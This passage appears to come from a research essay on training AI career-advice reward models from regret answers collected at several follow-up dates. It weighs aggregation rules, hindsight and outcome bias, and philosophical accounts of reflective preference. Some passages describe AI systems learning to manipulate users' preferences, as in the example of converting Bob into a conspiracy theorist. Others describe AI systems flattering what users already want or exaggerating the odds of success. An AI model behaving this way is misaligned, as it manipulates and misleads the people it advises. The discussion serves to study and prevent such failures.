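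With three dates, majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose people rank the replies hold, trial, leap on the first day; trial, leap, hold after one year; and leap, hold, trial after ten years. If each date supplies a third of the answers, hold ranks above trial in two-thirds of them, trial above leap in two-thirds, and leap above hold in two-thirds. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't give each reply a single score, would settle this by giving each piece of advice a third of the time. This reflects the disagreement fairly, but two users with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance.

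### Comparisons hide how much people care

Comparisons record which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose people rate hold 6 and leap 5 on the day, and 2 and 8 after ten years. If 60% of answers are early, hold wins most comparisons, but leap has the higher average rating. Hold averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, and leap averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting the model to ratings by least squares recovers these averages, while no method can reliably recover even their order from comparisons alone. A developer who collects single regret scores instead of comparisons therefore avoids Borda count, but the average still depends on the share of answers from each date.

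Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons do rank replies by their average value if the hidden context disturbs all replies in the same random way. Someone's mood on the day of the survey might meet this condition. The follow-up date probably doesn't, since the reason for asking at several dates is that time may affect regret over acting and regret over not acting in different ways.

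The closest experiment pooled labels made for different purposes, not at different dates. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public data set in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of cases, the one trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. Pooling therefore produced a compromise that matched neither set of instructions.

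They also built a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, and used it to calculate how much of the variation in scores the reply explains. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two sets combined. A similar fall after pooling regret labels from two dates would suggest to a developer that the date matters, even if some dates were missing from the records.

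### Making the date an input

If the developer has recorded the dates, the reward model can take the follow-up horizon h as an input along with the request x and the reply y, and produce a score r(x, y, h). In the first example, it would learn that acting scores 0.85 points lower than staying on the day and 0.62 points higher after ten years. The two differences no longer cancel each other, and changing the number of early replies has little effect on the late score. The many early labels still improve the late scores, because the model can use them to learn what a risky job offer looks like and needs the late labels only to learn what changes with time.

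*AllotNet* (2026) has a similar design, though it concerns moral judgments about how to distribute humanitarian aid. It contains several sets of weights, each describing one way of judging, and a "gate" that uses recorded facts about the situation to set how much to rely on each. For regret labels, one set might put most weight on disruption and another on missed chances, and the gate could shift between them as the horizon grows. The researchers validated *AllotNet* on an artificial population whose preferences they had planted, so the results show little about how well such a gate would work with real people and sparse late answers.

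This approach only postpones the choice among dates. To train the AI that gives the advice, the developer still has to enter a value for h or combine the scores from several values, and either step favours some dates over others. The model will also produce a score for twenty years even when nobody has answered after more than five, and that score would depend largely on the form of the model. Still, keeping the date lets the developer apply any of the rules below and change the rule later without collecting new labels.

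### Choosing the weights openly

The most direct rule gives each date a fixed weight. If a developer has 900 early answers and 100 late ones and wants both dates to count equally, each late answer must count nine times as much as each early one. This makes the result less precise, because the 1,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. But the weights are visible, so people can argue about them.

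Economists have argued about such weights for decades, because people often plan to save or diet and then do otherwise. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a common model in which a person acts on a mixture of two sets of values:

$$U = \lambda u^L + (1 - \lambda)\, u^S$$

Here u^L is long-run utility, u^S is short-run utility, and λ is the weight on u^L at that moment. The equation describes what people do. An economist judging whether they are better off may count only u^L and treat choices dominated by u^S as mistakes.

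This model doesn't justify counting only the ten-year answers, because its long-run self is the person free of momentary temptation, and she could speak on any date. A user who is still cautious after a month's thought isn't giving in to an impulse, and her later self may be judging with different tastes. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also object that long-run utility violates the Pareto principle. The strong form of this principle ranks an option higher if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative. Counting only the ten-year answers violates it too, because if the user no longer cares after ten years whether she gave one month's notice or three, the two are treated as equal even though she cared a good deal at the time.

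Peitler and Schlag propose rescaling each self's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adding them up across selves. Suppose a user gives the following ratings.

| | On the day | After ten years | Sum of ratings | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Trial | 5.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 1.25 |
| Leap | 4 | 10 | 14 | 1.00 |

The plain sum ranks leap first because the user cares more about the choice after ten years. Rescaling gives her mild early preference the same weight as her strong late one, and the trial then ranks first. Peitler and Schlag derive a second version, in which the scale runs from the worst to the best possible outcome in the setting, even if neither is on offer. If those outcomes are worth 0 and 10 on both dates, the original ratings keep their proportions and leap ranks first again.

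An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce (2021) shows why someone might want the wider scale. Four children each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other, while a fifth child dies under the first option and is cured under the second. If the scale covers only these two options, one toy counts as much as a life. The narrow scale could similarly give an awkward first week as much weight as a stalled career. But the wider scale requires a developer to define the best and worst possible careers, and to assume that they mean the same to a person at 30 and at 40.

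Giving every date equal weight is not fully neutral, because the average depends on how many dates the developer picks. If 30% favour acting when surveyed on the day and 65% when surveyed ten years later, equal weights give 47.5%. Adding a one-week survey that also finds 30% lowers the average to 41.7%, even though it adds no information about what people think in the long run. Surveys taken close together are near-duplicates, like the extra versions of "leap".

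Sometimes an AI can reduce the conflict between early and late answers instead of weighing them against each other. Rasmusen (2012) models a person as three selves across time who cannot borrow against future income. Suppressing a vice would protect the later selves but harm the earlier one, but if a later self also transfers money to the earlier one, none of them is worse off. An AI could look for similar bargains in a career decision. If early answers are negative about moving mainly because the first months are expensive and frightening, it could advise the user to ask for a signing bonus or a right to return.

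No choice of weights removes the danger that the AI will change the people who give the later answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown conspiracy content at −100, but he would rate it at +100 after the AI changed him. An AI that adds up his ratings as they occur gains more than it loses by the third exposure, so it learns to convert him. Carroll and colleagues expect this problem to be worse if only the final self's rating counts, because the objections of earlier selves are then ignored. For career advice, the equivalent would be an AI that persuades people over years of conversation to want whatever they already have.

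### Training only where the dates agree

A developer could avoid weights by keeping only the pairs on which the answers from all dates agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a similar idea for people whose choices vary with circumstances. Roughly, they count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, and it ranks as many pairs as any standard can without overruling what people choose.

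In theory, pooling already ranks a pair correctly when early and late answers agree on it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a result about pairs that are consistent across hidden contexts, which follows from how Borda count works. If early and late answers both prefer a to b, then a also beats every option that b beats, so it collects more points. The reason to drop the other pairs is therefore to stop reply rates from deciding them. In practice, pooling can still misrank pairs on which early and late answers agree, because real reward models can't give each reply its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every person prefers one reply, but a model that scores replies by a weighted sum of their features ranks it below the other.

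In the example of hold, trial and leap, the two dates rank the replies in opposite orders, so no pair is kept. In other cases, the pairs that are kept will mostly concern how to carry out a decision. Early and late answers may well agree that resigning politely is better than resigning in anger, while disagreeing about whether to resign. The AI would then learn how to carry out either choice politely, but not which one to recommend. If the reward model ends up scoring "go" and "stay" equally, the AI keeps whatever bias it started with. Adding more dates removes more pairs. If the answers from each of four later surveys independently match the first-day answers on 80% of pairs, the answers from all five dates match on only 41%.

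Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version for preferences that change. The AI may do something only if every self, including selves the person could have become, considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This protects each self from what it would consider harm, but in many of their examples only inaction qualifies. If "doing nothing" means leaving the user in her present job, a single early objection would block a move, whatever the late answers were.

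### Protecting the date with the lowest score

The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score on any date is highest. With Borda points, hold gets 2 on the early date and 0 on the late one, leap gets 0 and 2, and the trial gets 1 on both. The lowest scores are 0 for hold, 0 for leap and 1 for the trial, so the rule picks the trial, whether early answers are 60% of the pool or 99%. The trial also wins with the ratings in the last table, where the lowest scores are 2 for hold, 4 for leap and 5.5 for the trial.

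That result is attractive because a reversible trial also gives the user information that no earlier answer could contain. But the rule selects options that aren't rated very low on any date, whether or not they are reversible. If the trial were worth 4.1 on both dates, the rule would still select it over the leap, giving up 5.9 points after ten years to gain 0.1 on the day. Where no compromise exists, the rule may favour the cautious option. In the earlier example of a move with an even chance of success, expected regret peaks at 3 for going and at 2 for staying, so the rule selects staying.

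Using the lowest estimate from several dates is sensitive to sampling error. If only 25 people answer after ten years, the share who favour an option has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The lowest of several such estimates will often be too low by chance, and it is most likely to come from a date with few replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested something close to a worst-case rule on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range instead of at its average. In the better of two versions, the model scored the harmful reply higher in 13% of jailbreak cases, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The rule worked there because a reply that was rated very low in one set of labels usually was harmful. In career advice, however, the lowest score may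 come from the date when the person's answer was mistaken.

### Showing the user the disagreement

An AI could report the conflict to the user instead of settling it during training. It might tell her that 30% of people in her position favour moving when asked on the day, and 65% when asked ten years later, and then explain what seems to trouble people on each date. A developer can check these specific claims against the records, unlike the vague reply that an AI might learn to give to avoid blame.

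The user may also know things about her situation that should affect the weights, and fixed weights can't take these into account. If she plans to retire in four years, what people think after ten years is little use to her. If she has no savings, a bad first year could matter more than anything later.

However, reporting the disagreement leaves the decision to the user's present self, who may give too little weight to a future self she finds hard to imagine. The presentation can also steer her. Keinan and Kivetz's prize lottery suggests that just thinking about a distant date can change a choice, so an AI that mentions the ten-year figure last, or dwells on it, is in effect recommending a move. If the developer uses immediate ratings of these reports as the reward, the AI may learn to stress whichever date supports what the user already wants. Rewarding it for stating both figures accurately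 would be safer.

Many users will then ask what the AI would advise, and the developer needs one of the other rules to answer them. The figures also have the same flaws as the labels used to calculate them. An AI that reports "65% after ten years" should also say how many people replied and that they faced the job market of a decade ago.

### Does asking again change the answer?

All these rules require answers from more than one date, but if the same people are asked repeatedly, their first answer may affect the second. They may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change, or they may take the second question as a hint that something went wrong. Asking after one month can even change the decision itself, if it prompts a user to admit that she dislikes her new job and to leave it.

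The BITE study shows how hard it is to separate these effects from a change of mind. Its follow-up asked whether participants would now rate the exchange any differently, which encourages people to revise their first answer instead of making a new judgment. Participants also filled in a survey every day for two weeks and could earn bonuses for doing so consistently. One participant told Gebreegziabher and colleagues that the study had made her more aware of her AI use, while another found nothing thought-provoking in one of his daily check-ins. The researchers acknowledge that the tool may have made people more deliberate or critical than they would otherwise have been. Because everyone received the same prompts, the size of that effect can't be calculated.

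Randomising the follow-up date avoids the problem. When a user asks for advice, the developer randomly picks one delay, such as one day, one year or ten years, and contacts her only then. The groups are alike on average at the start, so a difference between their answers reflects the delay, apart from differences in who replies and in what else was happening in the world. Every user should get the same notice, for example that the developer may contact her once during the next ten years, so that no group expects the question more than another.

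Asking each user only once requires more users. If answers from the same person on two dates have a correlation of 0.5, a developer would need four times as many users to measure the average change as precisely as by asking each user twice. The developer also couldn't tell whether a stable average hides regret fading in some people and appearing in others. The rule that keeps only agreed pairs would have to use agreement between groups instead of agreement within a person.

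A developer could recover some of this by asking each person more than one question on the one date she is surveyed. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, they add, two comparisons per person can reveal which types of people there are and how common each type is. For example, a user asked after ten years could say whether she would rather have stayed than moved, and whether she would have preferred a trial to either.

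A small additional group could answer on every date. Suppose 26% of that group report regret after ten years, compared with 20% of people asked for the first time. If similar shares of both groups reply, the earlier questions probably raised regret by about 6 percentage points. The developer could then decide whether to train on answers from repeatedly surveyed users or use them only to study how people change their minds.

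## Which date best expresses a person's reflective preferences?

Every way of combining answers from different dates gives some answers more influence than others, but an answer doesn't deserve more influence just because it came later. Suppose a user says on the day she takes a new job that it is the right decision, and says ten years later that she should have stayed in her old one. She may have learned something, calmed down, misremembered, or come to want different things. Whether her later answer deserves more trust depends on which of these happened.

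### Four reasons a verdict changes

| What changed | In the job example | Effect on the later verdict's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She finds out that the company breaks its promises about hours | Strengthens it, unless the news only concerns luck |
| Emotion | Her panic about resigning has passed | Usually strengthens it, though she may now give past misery too little weight |
| Memory | She forgets that her old department was about to close | Weakens it |
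| Values | She wanted status at 30 and wants time with her family at 40 | Neither strengthens nor weakens it by itself |

New information is the best reason to wait, because a person who has done a job for a year no longer has to guess what it is like. Letting emotions settle usually helps too. Someone who has just resigned may be frightened or elated, and either feeling can keep her from considering the rest of what she knows.

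Waiting until someone has recovered from a bad period can also make their answer misleading. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A patient wakes on Sunday without knowing whether he had a very painful operation on Saturday or is about to have a less painful one. He hopes he had the Saturday operation, because then it is over, although on Thursday he would have chosen the less painful one on Sunday. Harman defends this hope as reasonable. But a user asked after ten years in a job may likewise give little weight to two miserable years at the start because they are over, even though the next user who asks the AI still has those years ahead.

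The clearest reason to distrust a late answer is that the person's memory may be distorted. People have a motive to remember a bad choice kindly, because doing so reduces cognitive dissonance. Distorted memory can also be hard to distinguish from recovery, especially when an old fear has faded.

A user whose values change, however, can reach opposite verdicts on the two dates without making a mistake on either. She can know all the facts and remember them accurately both times.

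A single regret score combines all four changes. A developer could ask people why they changed their minds, but people often don't notice how much the outcome has influenced them.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this influence. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told how the war ended. Each of the other four groups was told a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

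Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%. Students who read the same facts but were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The average difference was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1.

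People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study, people estimated in 1972 how likely various events were during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Likewise, a user whose new company fails may sincerely say she always knew it was risky, even if she had thought it was safe.

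The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of the 1975 paper. The successful one, which had 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome.

### Outcome bias

Even someone who remembers the odds perfectly may judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by telling people both the odds and the result. In one case, a man with heart disease could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions from −3 to 3. They gave the doctor's decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded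 and −0.05 when the patient died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same result in a much larger sample. The 692 participants read the heart case, and each saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so part of the gap may reflect their idea of what makes a decision good. But the 44 people who thought outcomes shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

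Learning how a rejected option turned out has a similar effect. Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30.

| What the man chose | What he then learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |
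| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |

A user who stayed in her job could therefore come to think less of her decision merely because the company she turned down has done well.

Luck can also affect whom people trust. In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck, put the card back and then switched to the half-red one. A red card suggests that the unknown deck has many reds, so switching makes sense only after a black card. The classmate who lost the first draw therefore made a better decision than the one who won it. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and one became less willing. For the loser,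 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. An AI could likewise gain undeserved trust if its advice happens to turn out well.

All of these people were judging someone else's decision. Baron and Hershey did not test whether people judge their own decisions the same way, though they cite older experiments on dissonance that suggest they do.

### What a bad outcome can show

Good advice under uncertainty sometimes fails, so one failure says little about the advice. Suppose the AI tells a user that a move has a 70% chance of working out. With the payoffs used earlier (13 for success, 3 for failure and 8 for staying), moving is the better bet at 70% but would be the worse one if the true chance were 40%. If we are 90% confident in the AI's figure and think 40% is the only alternative, a single failure should reduce our confidence to

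$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.82$$

A developer with 100 similar users can learn much more. If 60 of their moves failed, a true success rate of 70% would be almost impossible to believe. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can legitimately change our beliefs about the odds in a series of similar decisions, even though they don't directly bear on whether a particular decision was sound when someone made it.

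Averaging over many users removes luck only if each user's luck is independent of the others'. If a recession hurts everyone who joined a start-up in the same year, we may learn little from a thousand failures except that there was a recession. Averaging doesn't remove hindsight bias either, because it pushes most people's memories in the same direction.

### The case for a better-informed self

Full-information accounts in philosophy give a stronger reason to trust later judgment than the fact that it comes after the result. On these accounts, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew enough. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives an influential version. It distinguishes A, a person as she is, from A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited imagination and no errors of reasoning. Roughly, something is good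 for A if A+ would want A to seek it if A+ were about to take A's place.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of himself and his situation, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, though Lonnie dislikes the idea. Lonnie's craving comes from not knowing what is wrong with him.

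The philosopher Richard Brandt applied a related idea to a job offer, in an example described in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988). A Harvard professor is considering a post in Los Angeles, and Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer it after "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning thorough criticism of his desires by facts and logic. The professor has to imagine the result, but a user who has spent a year in a new job has learned some of the relevant facts from experience, which makes her a partial version of A+.

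A person looking back on a decision still differs from A+, Railton's fully informed version of the original decision-maker, A. She knows only the life she chose, whereas A+ would also know the alternative. Her answer may also reflect what she now wants for herself, while A+ would advise A based on A's circumstances and tastes at the time. Railton distinguishes what A+ wants for himself from what he would want for A because the two can conflict. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more, but he might well want A to look for more. A follow-up question would therefore be closer to Railton's account if it asked "What would you have wanted yourself to choose, given your circumstances and tastes at the time?" rather than "Do you regret it?"

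The account also sets a standard that no adviser could meet in advance. If complete knowledge includes the fact that the company will fail, A+ would tell A to stay, even if nobody could have predicted the failure. Her verdict would identify the best choice for A, but not the most reasonable advice given what was known at the time.

Critics doubt that A+ could exist. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel objected that she would have to know what it is like to live each possible life, and that no single person can hold all those experiences in mind at once. Someone may be content in a small town partly because she has never known anything else, and a person with vivid knowledge of other lives can't experience that contentment as she does. Living the lives one after another wouldn't solve the problem, because each would affect how she experienced the next. If A+ forgot each life before starting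 another, she would have to compare them at the end by remembering outlooks she no longer shared.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that absorbing enough experience to become fully informed would also change a person's character. A+, the fully informed version of A, might then be a stranger to her, and A would need a reason to accept a stranger's view of what is good for her.

The same difficulty affects real follow-ups. The closest match to A+ in a developer's data would be someone who left a secure job for a start-up and later returned to a secure job. But she tried the two kinds of job in one order and at different ages, and she probably returned because the start-up had disappointed her. People who were happy at start-ups would be missing from the comparison. Sobel's and Rosati's objections undermine the idea that one late answer could have final authority because it comes from the best-informed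 self. More information can still be useful, since Lonnie clearly benefits from knowing that he is dehydrated.

### Why being glad later isn't enough

People often decide by predicting how they will feel about a choice afterwards. Harman begins with cases where this seems sensible, such as working on a paper instead of going to the cinema, or accepting lower pay for more time with one's family. She reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

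1. I will later be glad that I made this choice, and my being glad will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what matters, I should have that preference now.
3. Therefore I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. Therefore I should make this choice.

Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring, on balance, what one did, rather than feeling happy about it. She uses "regret" for the opposite preference, which is close to the strict meaning of a regret label.

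Harman rejects the second premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. The premise resembles a more plausible principle about beliefs. If you know that you will be better informed tomorrow and will then believe something, you have reason to believe it now, just as you would if an expert told you. This works because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter is the same on both days. But what you can reasonably prefer may change, because it depends partly on whom you love.

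Harman's counterexample is a 14-year-old who is considering having a child. The girl can predict that she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. She should still wait until she is older, because her life would go much better. Her later reason for being glad is her love for a particular child, and she can't love that child before it exists. The same argument applies to parents who decide against treating a baby's deafness and later love the person their child has become, though Harman acknowledges that her view of that choice is controversial.

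The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be more intensely glad to have had the child than to have avoided it, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. A developer who measured strength of feeling on a nine-point scale would learn to recommend having the fifth child.

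According to Harman, a choice usually makes someone glad because it was better, so her later gladness is a good sign that it was, though not proof. Her gladness stops being a good sign when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone, or when she can't identify with who she would otherwise have become. A follow-up survey could check for some of these cases by asking whether she met a partner or had a child as a result of the decision.

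Another reason for developers to survey people who stayed as well as people who moved is that answers from both groups are harder to dismiss than answers from one. In Harman's cases, people would be glad whichever way they chose. Those cases therefore give no reason to doubt that someone should move if she knows that she would reasonably be glad to have moved and would reasonably regret having stayed. Harman leaves open whether even this inference could fail, which would require someone to reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way she should care about.

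The philosopher R. Jay Wallace developed the point about attachment in a 2013 book. He argues that if we value a person or project unconditionally, we cannot wish it away, so we cannot wholeheartedly wish away the events it depended on. This can commit us to affirming a decision that was wrong when we made it, though affirming it doesn't make it right. A user who took a bad job in another city on an AI's poor advice, and met her husband there, may be unable to regret the move.

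Attachments of this kind could make an AI bolder. Suppose that 40 of 100 moves and 28 of 100 decisions to stay deserve regret when judged only as career decisions. After ten years, new attachments have removed half of the regret among people who moved, many of whom changed cities, and a quarter of the regret among people who stayed. The developer then sees 20 regrets over moving and 21 over staying, and could conclude that the advice to move was at least as good as the advice to stay.

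L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, transform a person in two ways. They teach her what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and they change what she cares about. Before choosing such an experience, she doesn't know enough to value the outcome properly. Afterwards she knows more, but she judges by preferences that the choice helped to create, so her judgment isn't neutral at either date.

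A job change is rarely as profound as parenthood, but one of Harman's examples comes close. A man who dislikes authority and doesn't mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves. He expects the army to make him tough and respectful, and to make him value those traits. He would be glad he joined, but Harman denies that this shows he should join. An ambitious company could similarly teach a user to value ambition. An AI trained on late answers would then learn to recommend employers that get people to adopt the employer's values, whether or not those people had any reason to want this when they joined.

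An adviser who justifies a recommendation by predicting that the person will be glad of it also takes on some responsibility for what that person becomes. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that such predictions have limits as a justification for making a decision for someone else. A user of an AI still decides for herself, but "you'll be glad you did it" can persuade her, and training the AI only on answers given long after the decision would reward it for making that prediction come true.

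### The claims of the person who chose

An early judgment avoids several of these problems. On the day of the decision, the user knows why she is inclined to go, what frightens her and what she could bear to lose. She doesn't know the result yet, so it can't distort her view of the odds. She also has the same attachments and values as when she asked for advice. If an AI's job is to help her as she was then, it seems odd to judge its advice by standards she acquired later.

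But her judgment on the day is not yet a reflective preference, because she may be badly informed about the job. The experiments with simulated purchases showed that an AI can easily raise expectations before the facts are known. Her early values deserve more weight than her early forecasts, and a developer can keep the former while correcting the latter.

A person may have reason to care now about what she will want later. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer partly agrees with Parfit that theories based on people's desires struggle to explain why future reasons should matter now, and holds that future reasons sometimes have authority over a present decision. For example, someone who doesn't yet care about her pension has a reason to save if she will care about it at 70.

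*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* describes a related philosophical puzzle about how to treat cases in which a person wants some future state of affairs but no longer wants it when it arrives. At 30, the user may want to be running a department at 40. If she gets there and no longer cares, the decade was a success if we count only her early desire, but the promotion is worthless to her if we count only her later one.

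In a 2019 book, Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over her life should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. He doesn't derive a single correct set of weights, and people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to selves who are distant from them in time or outlook.

If Pettigrew is right, no single date expresses everything that matters about a choice that changes someone. But a developer can give weight to a self's values without accepting its factual mistakes. If a past self believed a false promise about hours and a future self misremembers the odds, the developer can correct both errors before counting each self's values.

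### A proposal, tested on the job decision

A developer can keep the benefits of waiting while limiting its distortions by asking once, when the user is likely to know the main consequences, and showing her the original reasons and odds. The developer would ask about the quality of the decision separately from its outcome.

In the job example, she should by then have seen a full year's work, a pay review and whether the company keeps its promises. Each further month would add less to what she knows about the job, while leaving more time for her to forget details, go through unrelated events and form new attachments. Decisions whose consequences take longer to appear need a later date. People who stayed in their old jobs should be asked on the same date and given whatever information is available about the company they turned down.

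Before answering, the user would see what she had told the AI, what it had advised and how likely it had said success was. She would then answer questions such as these:

- Given what you could have known then, was this a good decision?
- How has it turned out so far?
- Have the things you want from work changed since you decided, and if so, how?

Separate answers are useful because advice can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose an AI tells two groups of 100 people that a move has a 70% chance of success. The true chance is 70% for one group and 40% for the other. Everyone moves, and everyone whose move fails regrets it. Suppose also that outcome bias persists, so a third of the people whose move failed call the decision poor even when shown the original odds.

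| | Accurate odds | Exaggerated odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success that the AI gave | 70% | 70% |
| Moves that succeeded | 70 | 40 |
| People who regret moving | 30 | 60 |
| People who call the decision poor | 10 | 20 |

With the plain regret question, 30 people count against the AI even though its advice to them was sound. The question about quality removes most of this penalty, but it also makes the bad advice look acceptable, because moving was sensible for anyone who believed the AI's figure. We can detect the AI's exaggeration only by comparing the odds it stated with the actual results.

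A developer should therefore use outcomes to correct the odds, and use people's judgments to learn how much each outcome matters to them. With the earlier payoffs, the move with exaggerated odds was worth only 7 on average, less than the 8 from staying, so the reward model should score the advice to move below the advice to stay. The move with accurate odds was worth 10, so the advice to move should score above the advice to stay, even for the 30 people whose move failed.

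The experiments on bias are a reason to be cautious about the question on quality. The outcome influenced both Fischhoff's students, who had the original facts in front of them, and Baron and Hershey's, who knew the exact odds. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. Showing people their original reasons first may therefore reduce the bias, but it probably won't eliminate it.

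The developer could measure the remaining bias by showing other people the same records without the outcomes. If users whose moves failed rate their decisions a point lower than these outsiders do, and users whose moves succeeded rate them a point higher, most of the gap probably comes from knowing the result. The outsiders can judge whether a user's choice made sense given what she said she valued, though they can't decide what she should value.

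The proposal works less well for people who stayed and never learn what they missed. It also depends on a record the AI helped create. If the AI persuaded the user that she cared mainly about adventure, her original reasons may have come partly from the AI. Asking her what she wants before the AI gives any advice would reduce this risk.

### When values have changed

The hardest case is when a person's values change, because accurate records and memories don't resolve it. Suppose a user who wants status takes a demanding job at 30. The company keeps its promises and she succeeds. At 40 she says the decision was good by her old standards, but she now wishes she had spent those years with her family. Asking her after one year would probably have avoided this conflict, but it would have missed her views at 40, when she also has to live with the result.

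It helps to know why her values changed. If people who stayed in quieter jobs also come to care more about family by 40, the demanding job probably didn't cause the change. An AI can then tell the next 30-year-old that many people's priorities shift this way, and that hers may too. If the shift appears only among people who took demanding jobs, they may be reacting to the long hours, or they may have learned something they could only learn by working them. If the job instead makes people care more about status, their later approval is weak evidence for recommending it, for the same reason as in the army example.

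None of this settles how much a 30-year-old should sacrifice for the person she will probably become. Railton defines a person's good at a particular time and sets aside how her interests change, while Pettigrew counts both her present and future selves but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A developer who trains an AI only on the younger or the older self's verdict gives that self all the weight, and later users may never learn that the developer made this choice.
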